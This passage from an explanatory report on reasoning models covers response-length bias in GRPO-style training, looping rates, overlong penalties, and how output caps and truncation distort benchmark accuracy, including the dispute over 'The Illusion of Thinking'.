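Tests of models with adjustable effort support this. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on medical benchmarks. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which have low, medium and high effort settings, scored better at higher effort on almost every benchmark. Both also wrote more on the questions they got wrong. Warner and colleagues explain that harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so long wrong answers aren't evidence that thinking longer causes errors.

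Some of the text is clearly unnecessary, though. On benchmarks with automatically checkable answers, the open-weight model GLM 4.7 nearly matched GPT-5.2 at medium effort, but it wrote about 2,700 tokens on average, while GPT-5.2 wrote fewer than 500. DeepSeek admits that R1 sometimes reasons excessively about simple questions.

### The length bias in the training objective

The usual version of GRPO also puts an unintended pressure on length. It averages the loss over the tokens of each answer before averaging over the group, so each token of answer i gets the weight

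A_i / |o_i|

where A_i is the answer's advantage and |o_i| is its length in tokens. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, and one has 1,000 tokens and the other 8,000. The weight per token is −0.00058 in the short answer and about −0.00007 in the long one, an eighth as much. Training does less to discourage each step of the long answer, including the steps that kept it going. Among right answers, the tokens of short ones get the stronger reinforcement. The bias thus favours short right answers and long wrong ones.

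The overall direction of this length bias depends on how often the model is right. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that low accuracy makes responses longer and high accuracy makes them shorter. According to the paper, the bias is minor in GRPO, where the two pressures roughly balance. In GSPO, a related algorithm that clips whole responses at once, right answers dominate the updates and responses tend to shrink. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives some evidence that the growth comes from wrong answers, since a simpler training method produced longer responses when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones.

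Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm whose formula doesn't include this step. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

Their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead. It also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, because that division gives extra weight to questions that almost all attempts get right or almost all get wrong. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with each algorithm. Responses got longer in both runs while the reward was rising. Once the reward began to level off, responses kept getting longer with GRPO but not with Dr. GRPO. On five benchmarks, the two trained models had similar accuracy, but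 the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were much shorter.

The correction saves tokens but shouldn't be expected to improve accuracy. *VL Norm* (2025) compares ways of averaging the loss, using models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics and a number puzzle called CountDown. The original GRPO averaging scored 0.680 overall, and the Dr. GRPO version scored 0.662.

#### How much of the growth the bias explains

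The bias probably explains little of the growth in R1-Zero's answers. It should lengthen wrong answers much more than right ones, but Liu and colleagues found that both grew about eightfold. They left out responses that reached the length cap, which may hide some very long failures. Still, the objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by length.

DeepSeek suggests that the choice of algorithm also affects length through the penalty for drifting from the reference model. PPO subtracts this penalty from the reward at every token, so a long answer accumulates a larger total penalty. GRPO puts the penalty directly in the loss, which removes this possible pressure to keep answers short.

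*R²PO* (2026) also found only a small effect on easy questions. Between an early GRPO checkpoint and a later one, wrong answers to 100 grade-school problems grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while right answers stayed at 212. With so few problems, even that difference could be due to chance.

Mellum 2, a coding model from the software company JetBrains, is better evidence that rewarding correct answers can lengthen responses without the length bias. The *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes an Instruct and a Thinking variant built from the same base, each with its own reinforcement learning. The Instruct variant's SFT examples contained no reasoning traces, but during an early reinforcement-learning run it began to reason at length in its answers, repeatedly writing "Wait". The published training recipe gives every token equal weight regardless of response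 length, so if the early run also used it, the length bias can't be the cause.

### Cut-off chains, redundant checks and loops

A response can reach the output cap because a sound chain of reasoning needed more tokens. A higher cap helps in that case, as it seems to have done for R1-Zero. A model may also have found the answer already and be checking it repeatedly. A higher cap then lets it finish, but the extra checking uses tokens without benefit. If the model is stuck in a loop, no cap is high enough for it to finish. A count of responses that hit the cap doesn't distinguish these cases.

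Redundant checking is the hardest of these to measure, because only someone who knows the answer was right can tell that a check was redundant. Liu and colleagues came close to measuring it in R1-Zero. They chose questions on which the model had re-examined its work in at least one of eight attempts, then sampled 100 responses to each. On nearly half of the questions, responses in which the model re-examined its work were no more accurate than those in which it didn't.

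This suggests that self-reflection alone is a poor sign that the extra tokens helped. It doesn't mean half the checking was redundant, because checking can't raise accuracy on a question the model always gets right, and the experiment also counts useful corrections made before the first answer.

### How often models loop

Loops are easier to detect because software can search for repeated text. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, counted a response as looping if a 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. They tested open reasoning models on AIME 2024 and 2025 at different temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding).

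All the reasoning models looped at low temperature, and smaller ones looped more. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 looped in 76% of its responses and the 32-billion version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the model that generated its training traces. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped more on the hardest problems (51%) than on the easiest (13%). Several chat models hardly looped at all.

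Higher temperatures removed most of the looping. This is why developers recommend running such models with some randomness, and why a test with greedy decoding can make them look much worse than they are in normal use.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, compared reasoning and chat modes directly. Their benchmark, LoopBench, contains 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, such as long division, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. They distinguish numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences. The table gives the share of responses that looped for commercial models with thinking off and on:

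| Model | Statement loops, off | Statement loops, on | All loops, off | All loops, on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.3% | 1.1% | 16.3% | 15.1% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 16.7% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat and Reasoner | 0.6% | 1.3% | 8.3% | 12.3% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 1.4% | 4.9% | 20.8% | 23.4% |

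Thinking increased statement loops in all six models, though for Gemini and Claude the increase was only two responses out of 700. Four of the six looped less overall with thinking on, because numerical loops became less common. Reasoning training therefore largely explains repeated sentences, but not loops in general. Its effect on statement loops is clearer in small open models. Qwen3-8B produced them in 10.4% of its responses, compared with 1.7% for its base model. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 produced them in 44.9%.

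These rates come from tasks that Duan and colleagues chose because they tend to cause loops. On AIME 2025, the open reasoning models looped on at most 3 of 30 problems, and most of the commercial models looped on none. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model looped on 2 of the 30 problems in Duan and colleagues' test, compared with 37% of responses in the low-temperature test by Pipis and colleagues.

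Duan and colleagues see no link between looping and model size, which appears to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But in Duan and colleagues' data, statement loops become less common as size increases within each family. From the smallest to the largest model, the rate drops from 44.9% to 36.0% for the distilled Qwen models and from 10.4% to 4.3% for Qwen3. The total hides this decline because numerical loops became more common in the larger Qwen3 models. The two studies may therefore agree about statement loops, the kind that matters most for reasoning traces.

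### Why loops start and continue

Pipis and colleagues trace many loops to imperfect learning. Suppose a student model learns from traces in which the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and goes back to restate something 30% of the time. Going back is easy to learn. If the student can't tell which of n possible next steps is right, it spreads the 70% over all of them. In general, with a probability p of going back:

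probability of going back = p

probability of each possible next step = (1 − p) / n

With n = 5, each possible next step has a probability of 14%, so going back is now the most likely single choice. With greedy decoding, a student whose choices don't depend on how often it has already gone back will go back every time, even though the teacher usually moved forward.

The researchers reproduced this with a small network that had to find its way through a graph with five branches, only one of which led to the goal. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal 5.5% of the time, less than the 20% expected from picking a branch at random. When they trained it on walks that also explored wrong branches and ran it at a temperature of 1, it succeeded 72% of the time. The randomness got it out of loops, but the network still hadn't learned the right step, so its walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with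 24.6 for a perfect learner.

Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. In a second version, the teacher tried the five branches at random until it found the goal. The trained network gave slightly higher probabilities to the same branches each time it returned to the junction. With greedy decoding, it kept trying the same one or two and succeeded 44% of the time, but it succeeded about 99% of the time when its choices were partly random. Training on walks that favoured untried branches raised the greedy result to 100%.

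Traces from a real model look similar. OpenThinker3-1.5B was asked to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. Several times, it made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again. On another problem it kept restating one simple fact. QwQ-32B made progress on that problem when it took over from just before the loop.

Duan and colleagues also find that statement loops usually begin when the model is stuck. Before the text repeats word for word, the model restates the same ideas in different words, and more sentences than usual open with "But" or "Wait". Reasoning training amplifies these habits of self-correction. They can help when the model has another idea to try, but otherwise may only lead it to restart the same argument.

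Each repetition in a loop tends to make the next more likely. In the graph experiment, Pipis and colleagues made one in every thousand training examples an endless loop. This hardly affected the network's early choices, but after a few repetitions the probability of another repetition rose towards 100%.

### How often responses hit the cap

Few models reach a generous cap in ordinary use. Warner and colleagues capped responses at 32,000 tokens and used each developer's recommended sampling settings where these existed. Only seven of the 61 models hit the cap in more than about 1% of evaluations. MiroThinker 1.5 30B hit it in 13%, DASD 30B-A3B in 8%, and the other five in 3% or less. Medical questions may demand less reasoning than competition mathematics, so these rates may not apply to every task.

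Kojic and colleagues found that two small thinking models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, never closed their reasoning block on what they call a non-trivial fraction of prompts, and kept going until they ran out of space. Without a limit on reasoning, the models scored close to zero on benchmarks. The researchers therefore used a software feature that ends the reasoning after 32,000 tokens and makes the model answer.

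They suspect that the smallest Qwen models were not trained with reinforcement learning on their own attempts, since larger models in the same families stop more reliably. This fits the Qwen team's account of Qwen3, whose smaller models learned to reason by distillation. It is also plausible in principle, because training a model to imitate finished traces never penalizes it for failing to finish, whereas reinforcement learning can penalize an attempt that reaches the length limit.

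However, the tests used greedy or nearly greedy decoding, which Pipis and colleagues found makes loops common even in models that rarely loop otherwise. Warner and colleagues tested a Qwen3 4B thinking model with recommended settings, and it isn't among the seven that often hit the cap. In Duan and colleagues' tests, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model distilled from a later version of R1 looped less than any other open reasoning model, so distillation doesn't necessarily produce a model that can't stop. Greedy decoding, perhaps together with small size, could account for much of what Kojic and colleagues saw. Testing their explanation would require adding reinforcement learning to one of these small models and comparing how often it finishes before and after, at the recommended temperature.

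Mellum 2's results are weak evidence that reinforcement learning can help. After SFT alone, the Thinking variant scored 20.0% on AIME, below the Instruct variant's 29.9%. Reinforcement learning raised the Thinking score to 58.4%. Kojic and colleagues attribute the low initial score to a lack of practice in mathematical reasoning, but unfinished traces would lower the score in much the same way.

### Training models to stop

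Counting every attempt that reaches the length limit as a failure is the simplest way to discourage endless responses. But this also penalizes sound reasoning that needed more space, so the model gets contradictory signals about the same kind of step. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, avoids the rule for this reason.

DAPO's developers tried two alternatives while training Qwen2.5-32B. "Overlong filtering" leaves cut-off attempts out of the loss, so they neither help nor hurt. "Soft overlong punishment" adds a penalty that grows as a response nears the cap:

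| Response length | Penalty |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 16,384 tokens | 0 |
| 16,384 to 20,480 tokens | Falls steadily from 0 to −1 |
| Over 20,480 tokens | −1 |

Before any length penalty, a correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty zone, scores 0.5. Even at the cap, a correct answer scores 0, which is better than the −1 for a short wrong answer, so the reward doesn't favor giving up on a hard problem to save tokens.

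The developers added their changes one at a time and measured the score on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 runs of the test:

| Training method | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% |
| + overlong filtering | 36% |
| + looser upper limit on raising a token's probability | 38% |
| + soft overlong punishment | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + only questions with both right and wrong attempts | 50% |

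The two changes to over-long attempts brought 9 of the 20 points. Each change's separate contribution is less certain, because it can depend on what the developers had already added. Equal weighting, which removes the length bias within each group of answers, brought only one point. The developers kept it because it made training more stable and the growth in length healthier. They had noticed that very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words, which the original averaging barely discouraged.

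*VL Norm* tested two ways of handling over-long attempts on CountDown with a 3-billion-parameter model, and neither worked well. Overlong filtering, which leaves attempts that exceed the length cap out of training, led to the longest responses, probably because the model isn't penalized for exceeding the cap. Soft punishment, a length penalty, led to the shortest responses but also limited exploration and accuracy. The best run used neither method and reached an average score of 0.913 with the paper's own way of weighting responses by length. A length penalty can thus help or hurt, depending on the task and how much the model needs to explore to find good solutions.

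Mellum 2 combines the two ideas by applying a soft penalty below the cap and excluding attempts that exceed it from training. Kojic and colleagues also reduced the reward for correct answers with many words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm", to stop the Instruct variant from reasoning at length. Near the end of training, mathematics responses contained an average of 0.6 such words, compared with 7.3 in a run without this penalty. The rate per 1,000 characters fell from 0.75 to 0.21, which implies that the average response shrank from roughly 9,700 characters to 2,900.

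Even with the penalty, the Instruct variant's AIME score rose from 29.9% to 41.7% during reinforcement learning. Kojic and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the run without the penalty, and its longer responses may well have scored higher.

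## How much accuracy is lost when the output is cut off?

A reasoning trace and the answer that follows it usually count toward the same output limit. If the trace reaches the limit, the model never writes an answer, however good its reasoning was. The loss in accuracy depends on how many traces finish within the limit and how often an unfinished trace still yields the right answer.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured both. They ran Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, using greedy decoding and a cap on everything the model wrote. Let F(b) be the share of traces that finish within a cap of b tokens, α_c the accuracy of the finished traces and α_t the accuracy of the unfinished ones. Every trace belongs to one group or the other, so overall accuracy is a weighted average:

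accuracy(b) = F(b) · α_c + (1 − F(b)) · α_t

At a cap of 512 tokens, 37.4% of the traces finished, and 99.0% of those were right. The other 62.6% ran out of room and were right 31.8% of the time:

0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%

With thinking off, the same model scored 93.1% under the same 512-token cap and wrote 152 tokens on average instead of 460. Thinking mode also reached 93.1% with a cap of 2,048 tokens, so the 36-point gap at 512 tokens came mainly from answers being cut off.

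An unfinished trace can be scored as correct because the scoring software takes the last number in the text when it finds no marked answer. Nie and colleagues argue that this fallback favors thinking mode, whose score at 512 tokens would fall below 6% without it. But that figure seems to count only responses with an explicit "Final answer" marker, which 6.1% of the thinking responses contained. In non-thinking mode at 256 tokens, 0.6% contained one. Both modes therefore seem to rely on the fallback, and it isn't clear which benefits more.

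### The point at which reasoning pays

Reasoning breaks even when the weighted average equals N, the accuracy with reasoning off. Solving for the share of traces that must finish gives:

F = (N − α_t) / (α_c − α_t) = (93.1 − 31.8) / (99.0 − 31.8) ≈ 91%

So if the accuracies stay fixed, about 91% of traces must finish for thinking mode to match non-thinking mode. The share is this high because non-thinking mode gets almost everything right. If non-thinking mode scored 60%, thinking mode would match it once 42% of traces finished.

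In practice, both accuracies change as the cap rises. Easy questions need short traces, so they finish first. Raising the cap adds harder questions to the finished group, which lowers its accuracy. On MATH-500, it fell from 100% at 1,024 tokens to 78.7% at 2,048. (The 100% is a single problem, since only 0.2% of the 500 traces finished at the lower cap.) The accuracy of unfinished traces rose from 17.8% to 36.5%, presumably because a longer partial trace is more likely to have reached the answer already. Predicting the score at 2,048 tokens from the accuracies at 1,024 would have given about 32%, but the model scored 44.0%.

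The estimate works better on GSM8K, where about 93% of traces finished within 2,048 tokens and the two modes scored about the same. Pilot runs on 50 GSM8K problems predicted the scores at various caps with a typical error of 3.5 points. That is accurate enough to rule out a clearly unsuitable cap, but a close decision requires a test at the intended cap.

### Harder problems and newer models

| Test (Qwen3-8B) | Cap | Thinking off | Thinking on |
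| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 256 | 87.5% | 18.0% |
| GSM8K | 512 | 93.1% | 56.9% |
| Five BIG-Bench Hard tasks | 512 | 66.4% | 45.8% |
| Five BIG-Bench Hard tasks | 1,024 | 75.1% | 73.6% |
| Five BIG-Bench Hard tasks | 2,048 | 75.1% | 86.0% |
| MATH-500 | 2,048 | 68.4% | 54.8% |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | 68.6% | 71.0% |

The BIG-Bench Hard tasks cover logic, dates, causes and keeping track of objects. Once the traces had room to finish, thinking mode did much better on some of these tasks. It led by about 30 points on questions about dates at 2,048 tokens, but was still 3.7 points behind on questions about causes.

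The MATH-500 figures come from runs on one type of GPU. On another type, Nie and colleagues measured 64.4% with thinking off and 44.0% with thinking on at 2,048 tokens. Non-thinking mode scored higher on both types, but the thinking-mode score differed by 11 points between them, so the size of the gap is uncertain. At 4,096 tokens, thinking mode's 2.4-point lead on 500 problems is too small to establish that it had overtaken non-thinking mode.

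With output limited to 2,048 tokens, thinking mode's score on MATH-500 fell from 81.4% on the easiest of five difficulty levels to 21.6% on the hardest. The researchers conclude that truncation lowers accuracy more on harder problems. Harder problems need longer traces, but the paper gives no scores by level with thinking off. Those scores presumably also fall as difficulty rises, so the gap between the modes may not widen.

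The paper also reports that the loss grows with model size. Its own data suggest a different explanation:

| Model, GSM8K at 512 tokens | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.1% | 56.9% | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-32B (120 problems) | 98.3% | 60.0% | 38.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.2% | 15.5% | 77.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.5% | 18.4% | 77.1 |

Within each generation, the gap hardly changes with model size. It doubles between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 because the newer models' traces are longer. The median GSM8K trace was 540 tokens for Qwen3-8B and 993 for Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5-27B was still behind with a 4,096-token cap, at 87.5% accuracy against 98.0%. A cap that suits one generation can therefore be much too low for the next.

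### Phi-4 on basic arithmetic

A reasoning-tuned model can also be less accurate than its chat version even without a tight cap on output length. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) gave 53 models 14 simple tasks, such as adding, sorting or finding the median of a list of numbers. The models included Microsoft's Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning, which both have 14 billion parameters.

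| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4 | 78.92% | 379 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.23% | 6,066 |
| Phi-4-reasoning, capped at 1,024 tokens | 53.48% | 1,014 |

With the output cap, Phi-4-reasoning scores 25.4 points lower than Phi-4. The gap is 6.7 points without the cap, so the cap accounts for the other 18.8. Missing answers probably explain little of the 6.7-point gap, because the two models followed instructions at similar rates (97.5% for Phi-4 and 96.2% for Phi-4-reasoning). Srivastava and colleagues blame excessive checking. Both models solved one division problem correctly, but Phi-4 used 47 tokens, while Phi-4-reasoning used 1,456 and verified the result three times.

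The accuracy of a third version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, fell from 69.54% to 44.33% under the cap. The drop from 72% to 44% in the paper's introduction combines the uncapped score of one reasoning model with the capped score of the other.

Long reasoning has little room to improve accuracy on these tasks, since OpenAI's o3 scored 97% on them at every effort level. The result can't be extended to harder mathematics, where the earlier comparisons of matched pairs mostly favor the reasoning-tuned version.

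### Truncation as an evaluation fault

Evaluators often set an output cap once and use it for every model. If it is too low for the reasoning-tuned version, the benchmark partly measures the length of its traces. The way an evaluator scores unfinished responses then matters as much as the model does. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K at 512 tokens, the same set of thinking responses can produce any of these scores:

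| Treatment of unfinished responses | Score with thinking on |
| --- | --- |
| Count them as wrong | 37.0% |
| Take the last number in the text | 56.9% |
| Leave them out | 99.0% |

The score with thinking off was 93.1%, so the choice of rule alone determines whether reasoning appears to be a disaster or an improvement.

Leaving out unfinished responses is the most misleading choice, because it removes mostly hard questions, and only from one model's results. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in generated text, capped responses at 7,168 tokens and excluded the unfinished ones. This removed 12–13% of the responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash and none from GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. An even wordier model lost 19.2% of its responses, and the paper acknowledges that losses on this scale substantially weaken comparisons between models.

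Counting unfinished responses as wrong is fair if the output cap is part of the task, as it is for a product that must answer within a fixed time. But a missing answer isn't evidence of a wrong belief. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of how models label legal documents, therefore records unfinished responses separately. It found 17 that reached 32,768 tokens without a final answer. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) uses a narrower category, which includes only responses that reach the cap while still inside the reasoning trace and contain no answer tokens. This excludes programs that break off halfway and long traces that did lead to working code.

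Cutting off the output can greatly distort measured accuracy. In an audit reported in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), Phi-4-reasoning-plus hit the output cap in 95.7% of its attempts at one task. The rate fell to 8.1% in a retest with the cap raised to 24,287 tokens. On another task, it was still 48.5% even with the higher cap, and the pass rate for unfinished attempts was 45 percentage points lower than for finished ones.

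A low cap can also determine which models a study includes. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) limited responses to 3,072 tokens because their sampling methods take a lot of compute. They ran their main tests on Qwen3 with thinking off to make sure it gave an answer, and tested the thinking models separately. That is a reasonable choice, but the main results may not apply to reasoning-tuned models.

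The basic check is to record how many responses stop only because they reached the cap. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) calls this the truncation rate and shows how it changes with the cap for one model on one task:

| Cap | Truncation rate | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

The guide advises raising the cap and repeating the test whenever a low score comes with substantial truncation. If the truncation rate is near zero, the low score has another cause, perhaps the prompt or the software that extracts the answers. An evaluator comparing a matched pair should follow these steps separately for each version, and publish each version's truncation rate and the accuracy of its finished and unfinished responses.

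A pilot run can help set a suitable cap. *DiffAdapt* (2025) first ran each model with a cap of about 32,000 tokens, then lowered the cap to near the length of the longest response. For Qwen3-4B, the new cap was 1,500 tokens on GSM8K and 18,000 on AIME 2024. These numbers don't carry over to other models or settings. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, for example, about 7% of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K traces ran past 2,048 tokens.

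Some responses won't finish under any practical cap. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured how many items models could handle before failing, with reasoning on and off. In 16 pairs, the reasoning mode ran out of its 8,192 tokens before giving enough wrong answers to count as failing. With four times as many tokens, six of the 16 reached a proper result, two reached the end of the test, and eight ran out again. The study treats a result that ends at the cap as a lower bound on the model's ability, which is more accurate than a score of zero. Evaluators should also check for loops in the responses that still don't finish.

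### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about truncation began in June 2025, when Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) that reasoning models fail completely on puzzles above a certain size. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with V3. They allowed up to 64,000 tokens per response and sampled 25 responses for each puzzle size.

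One of the four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

On the smallest puzzles, the chat versions did as well as the reasoning-tuned ones or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning-tuned versions were clearly ahead. On larger puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero, and for the reasoning models this drop began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the reasoning models also wrote shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models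 had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus. In a replication, a model had stopped listing moves and written "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". In another puzzle, River Crossing, the player ferries pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Apple had scored the models as failing these cases. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They succeeded with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

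The complaint about River Crossing was correct, and Apple's revised paper includes only River Crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The argument about output limits is much weaker. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens, so the eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens and a 64,000-token cap allows 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapsed well before that limit, and suggests that the models ended their answers early.

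The revised paper by Shojaee and colleagues gives good evidence that the models were not running out of room or abbreviating correct solutions, because their errors came early. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. With ten disks, it came within the first 100 or so of about 1,000 moves.

Later tests also suggest that output limits are not the main cause. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test on similar pairs of models with a cap of 30,000 tokens, which no response reached. The reasoning-tuned versions did better than the chat versions, but accuracy still collapsed for all of them as the number of disks rose to eight. The researchers ran each test only once.

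Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so no single response had to be long. On Tower of Hanoi, it still began to fail at around eight disks. On River Crossing, it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It also had little trouble with the small puzzles that use a boat for two, where the models Apple tested had mostly failed at three pairs. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves very few valid routes. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles, and the failure on River Crossing was at least partly specific to the models Apple tested.

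If the output limit didn't cause the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, small errors may have added up. Suppose a model gets each move right with a probability of 99.73%, independently of the others. It then solves the puzzle 92% of the time with five disks, 50% with eight and 6% with ten, although it is equally reliable at every move. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with shuffled labels. Accuracy fell with the number of moves as expected if random errors accumulate.

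A constant error rate doesn't explain why the traces became shorter, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12. At a constant rate, the first error would come at about the same move on average in both cases. The errors also differ between puzzles. According to *LEAD* (2026), the errors OpenAI's o4-mini made in the Tower of Hanoi were mostly wrong choices of move. In Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, it mostly chose the right move and then recorded the new position wrongly.

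Apple was therefore right that these failures came mainly from errors in the work, not from the output cap. But its conclusion about general problem-solving is too strong. A person who knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi could also make a mistake while writing out 255 moves by hand, and models that failed at this could write a correct program for the puzzle. The tests also used models from 2025, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are weak evidence of where current models would fail.

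### Larger caps, forced endings and separate budgets

The simplest remedy for truncation is a higher token limit. On MATH-500, doubling the limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens raised Qwen3-8B's score from 54.8% to 71.0% with thinking on. The average response grew by only about half, from 1,706 to 2,567 tokens, because responses that finish early don't use the extra tokens. A higher limit just wastes tokens when a response is stuck in a loop.

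To save tokens, a developer can interrupt the reasoning trace and prompt the model to answer. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, using MATH-500 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. They cut each completed trace short, added a sentence stating that the model had enough information, and let it answer. The model kept over 90% of its correct answers with the first 75% of the trace, about 75% with the first 50%, and nearly 50% with the first 25%. Some wrong answers also became right.

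These results overstate how well forced endings would work in practice. The researchers knew the full length of each trace, so they could cut every one at the same fraction. A fixed cap would leave short traces intact and remove most of each long one, and long traces tend to come from the hardest problems.

Interrupted reasoning can also be worse than none. On AIME problems with restricted token budgets, *Broken Chains* (2026) found that a Gemini model scored 67% without reasoning and 17% with a truncated chain. Nie and colleagues found a similar drop on GSM8K when they let Qwen3-8B think for 256 tokens and then answer in non-thinking mode using the partial trace. It scored 67.6%, against 87.0% for non-thinking mode alone. The answers added only about eight tokens on average, so the model apparently took its answer from the unfinished trace instead of solving the problem.

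Short reasoning works better on tasks that need little of it. *Brief Is Better* (2026) tested a model on 200 tasks that required picking the right software function and filling in its inputs. The model got 44% right without reasoning, 64% with 32 tokens of reasoning and 58% with 64 tokens.

Another option is to give the reasoning and the answer separate budgets. Nie and colleagues built a system that first lets Qwen3-8B try a problem with thinking off, and accepts the answer if the response finishes within 512 tokens. Otherwise the model thinks for up to 4,096 tokens. If that trace doesn't finish either, a separate non-thinking pass reads it and writes an answer of up to 256 tokens. The expected gain over a shared budget is:

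gain = (1 − F) · (α_extract − α_t)

Here F is the share of traces that finish, and α_extract is the accuracy of the separate answer pass on unfinished traces. Separate budgets therefore help only if the answer pass is more accurate than the usual fallback, and they help most when many traces are cut off.

| Method on MATH-500 (Qwen3-8B) | Accuracy | Average tokens written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking off, cap 2,048 | 68.4% | 585 |
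| Thinking on, cap 4,096 | 71.0% | 2,567 |
| Thinking off first, then thinking with a shared budget of 4,096 | 71.8% | 2,565 |
| The same with a separate answer budget of 256 | 74.0% | 2,401 |
| The same with an answer budget of 512 and a second try | 78.8% | 2,645 |
| Majority vote of five answers with thinking off, cap 1,024 | 76.6% | 2,685 |
| Majority vote, with separate budgets when fewer than three answers agree | 83.6% | 3,499 |

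The basic version of separate budgets gained only 2.2 points over a shared budget at 4,096 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, where more traces hit the limit, it gained 12.2 points (67.2% against 55.0%) but still scored slightly below the model with thinking off. The larger answer budget matters more. It probably lets the model continue the work a little before it answers, so part of the gain may come from additional reasoning.

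A majority vote among five non-thinking answers did about as well as separate budgets for the same number of tokens. It scored 2.2 points lower, which is within the margin of error. Combining the two methods worked best because they fail on different problems. When at least three of the five answers agreed, the vote was right 88.9% of the time. On the other problems, it was right only 16.5% of the time, compared with 57.6% for separate budgets.

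The token counts in the table leave out the tokens read when the model processes the unfinished trace again. Including them raises the average from 2,645 to 3,931 tokens for separate budgets with the larger answer allowance, and from 3,499 to 4,122 for the combination with voting. Reading tokens is usually cheaper than writing them, but it still adds delay and expense.

Nie and colleagues also report a much larger gain for Qwen3.5-27B, from 45.0% with a shared budget to 79.5% with separate ones. However, they calculated the individual shared-budget scores by subtracting the reported gain from the separate-budget scores, so those scores can't be used to check the gain independently.

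## Do reasoning-tuned vision models perceive images less well?

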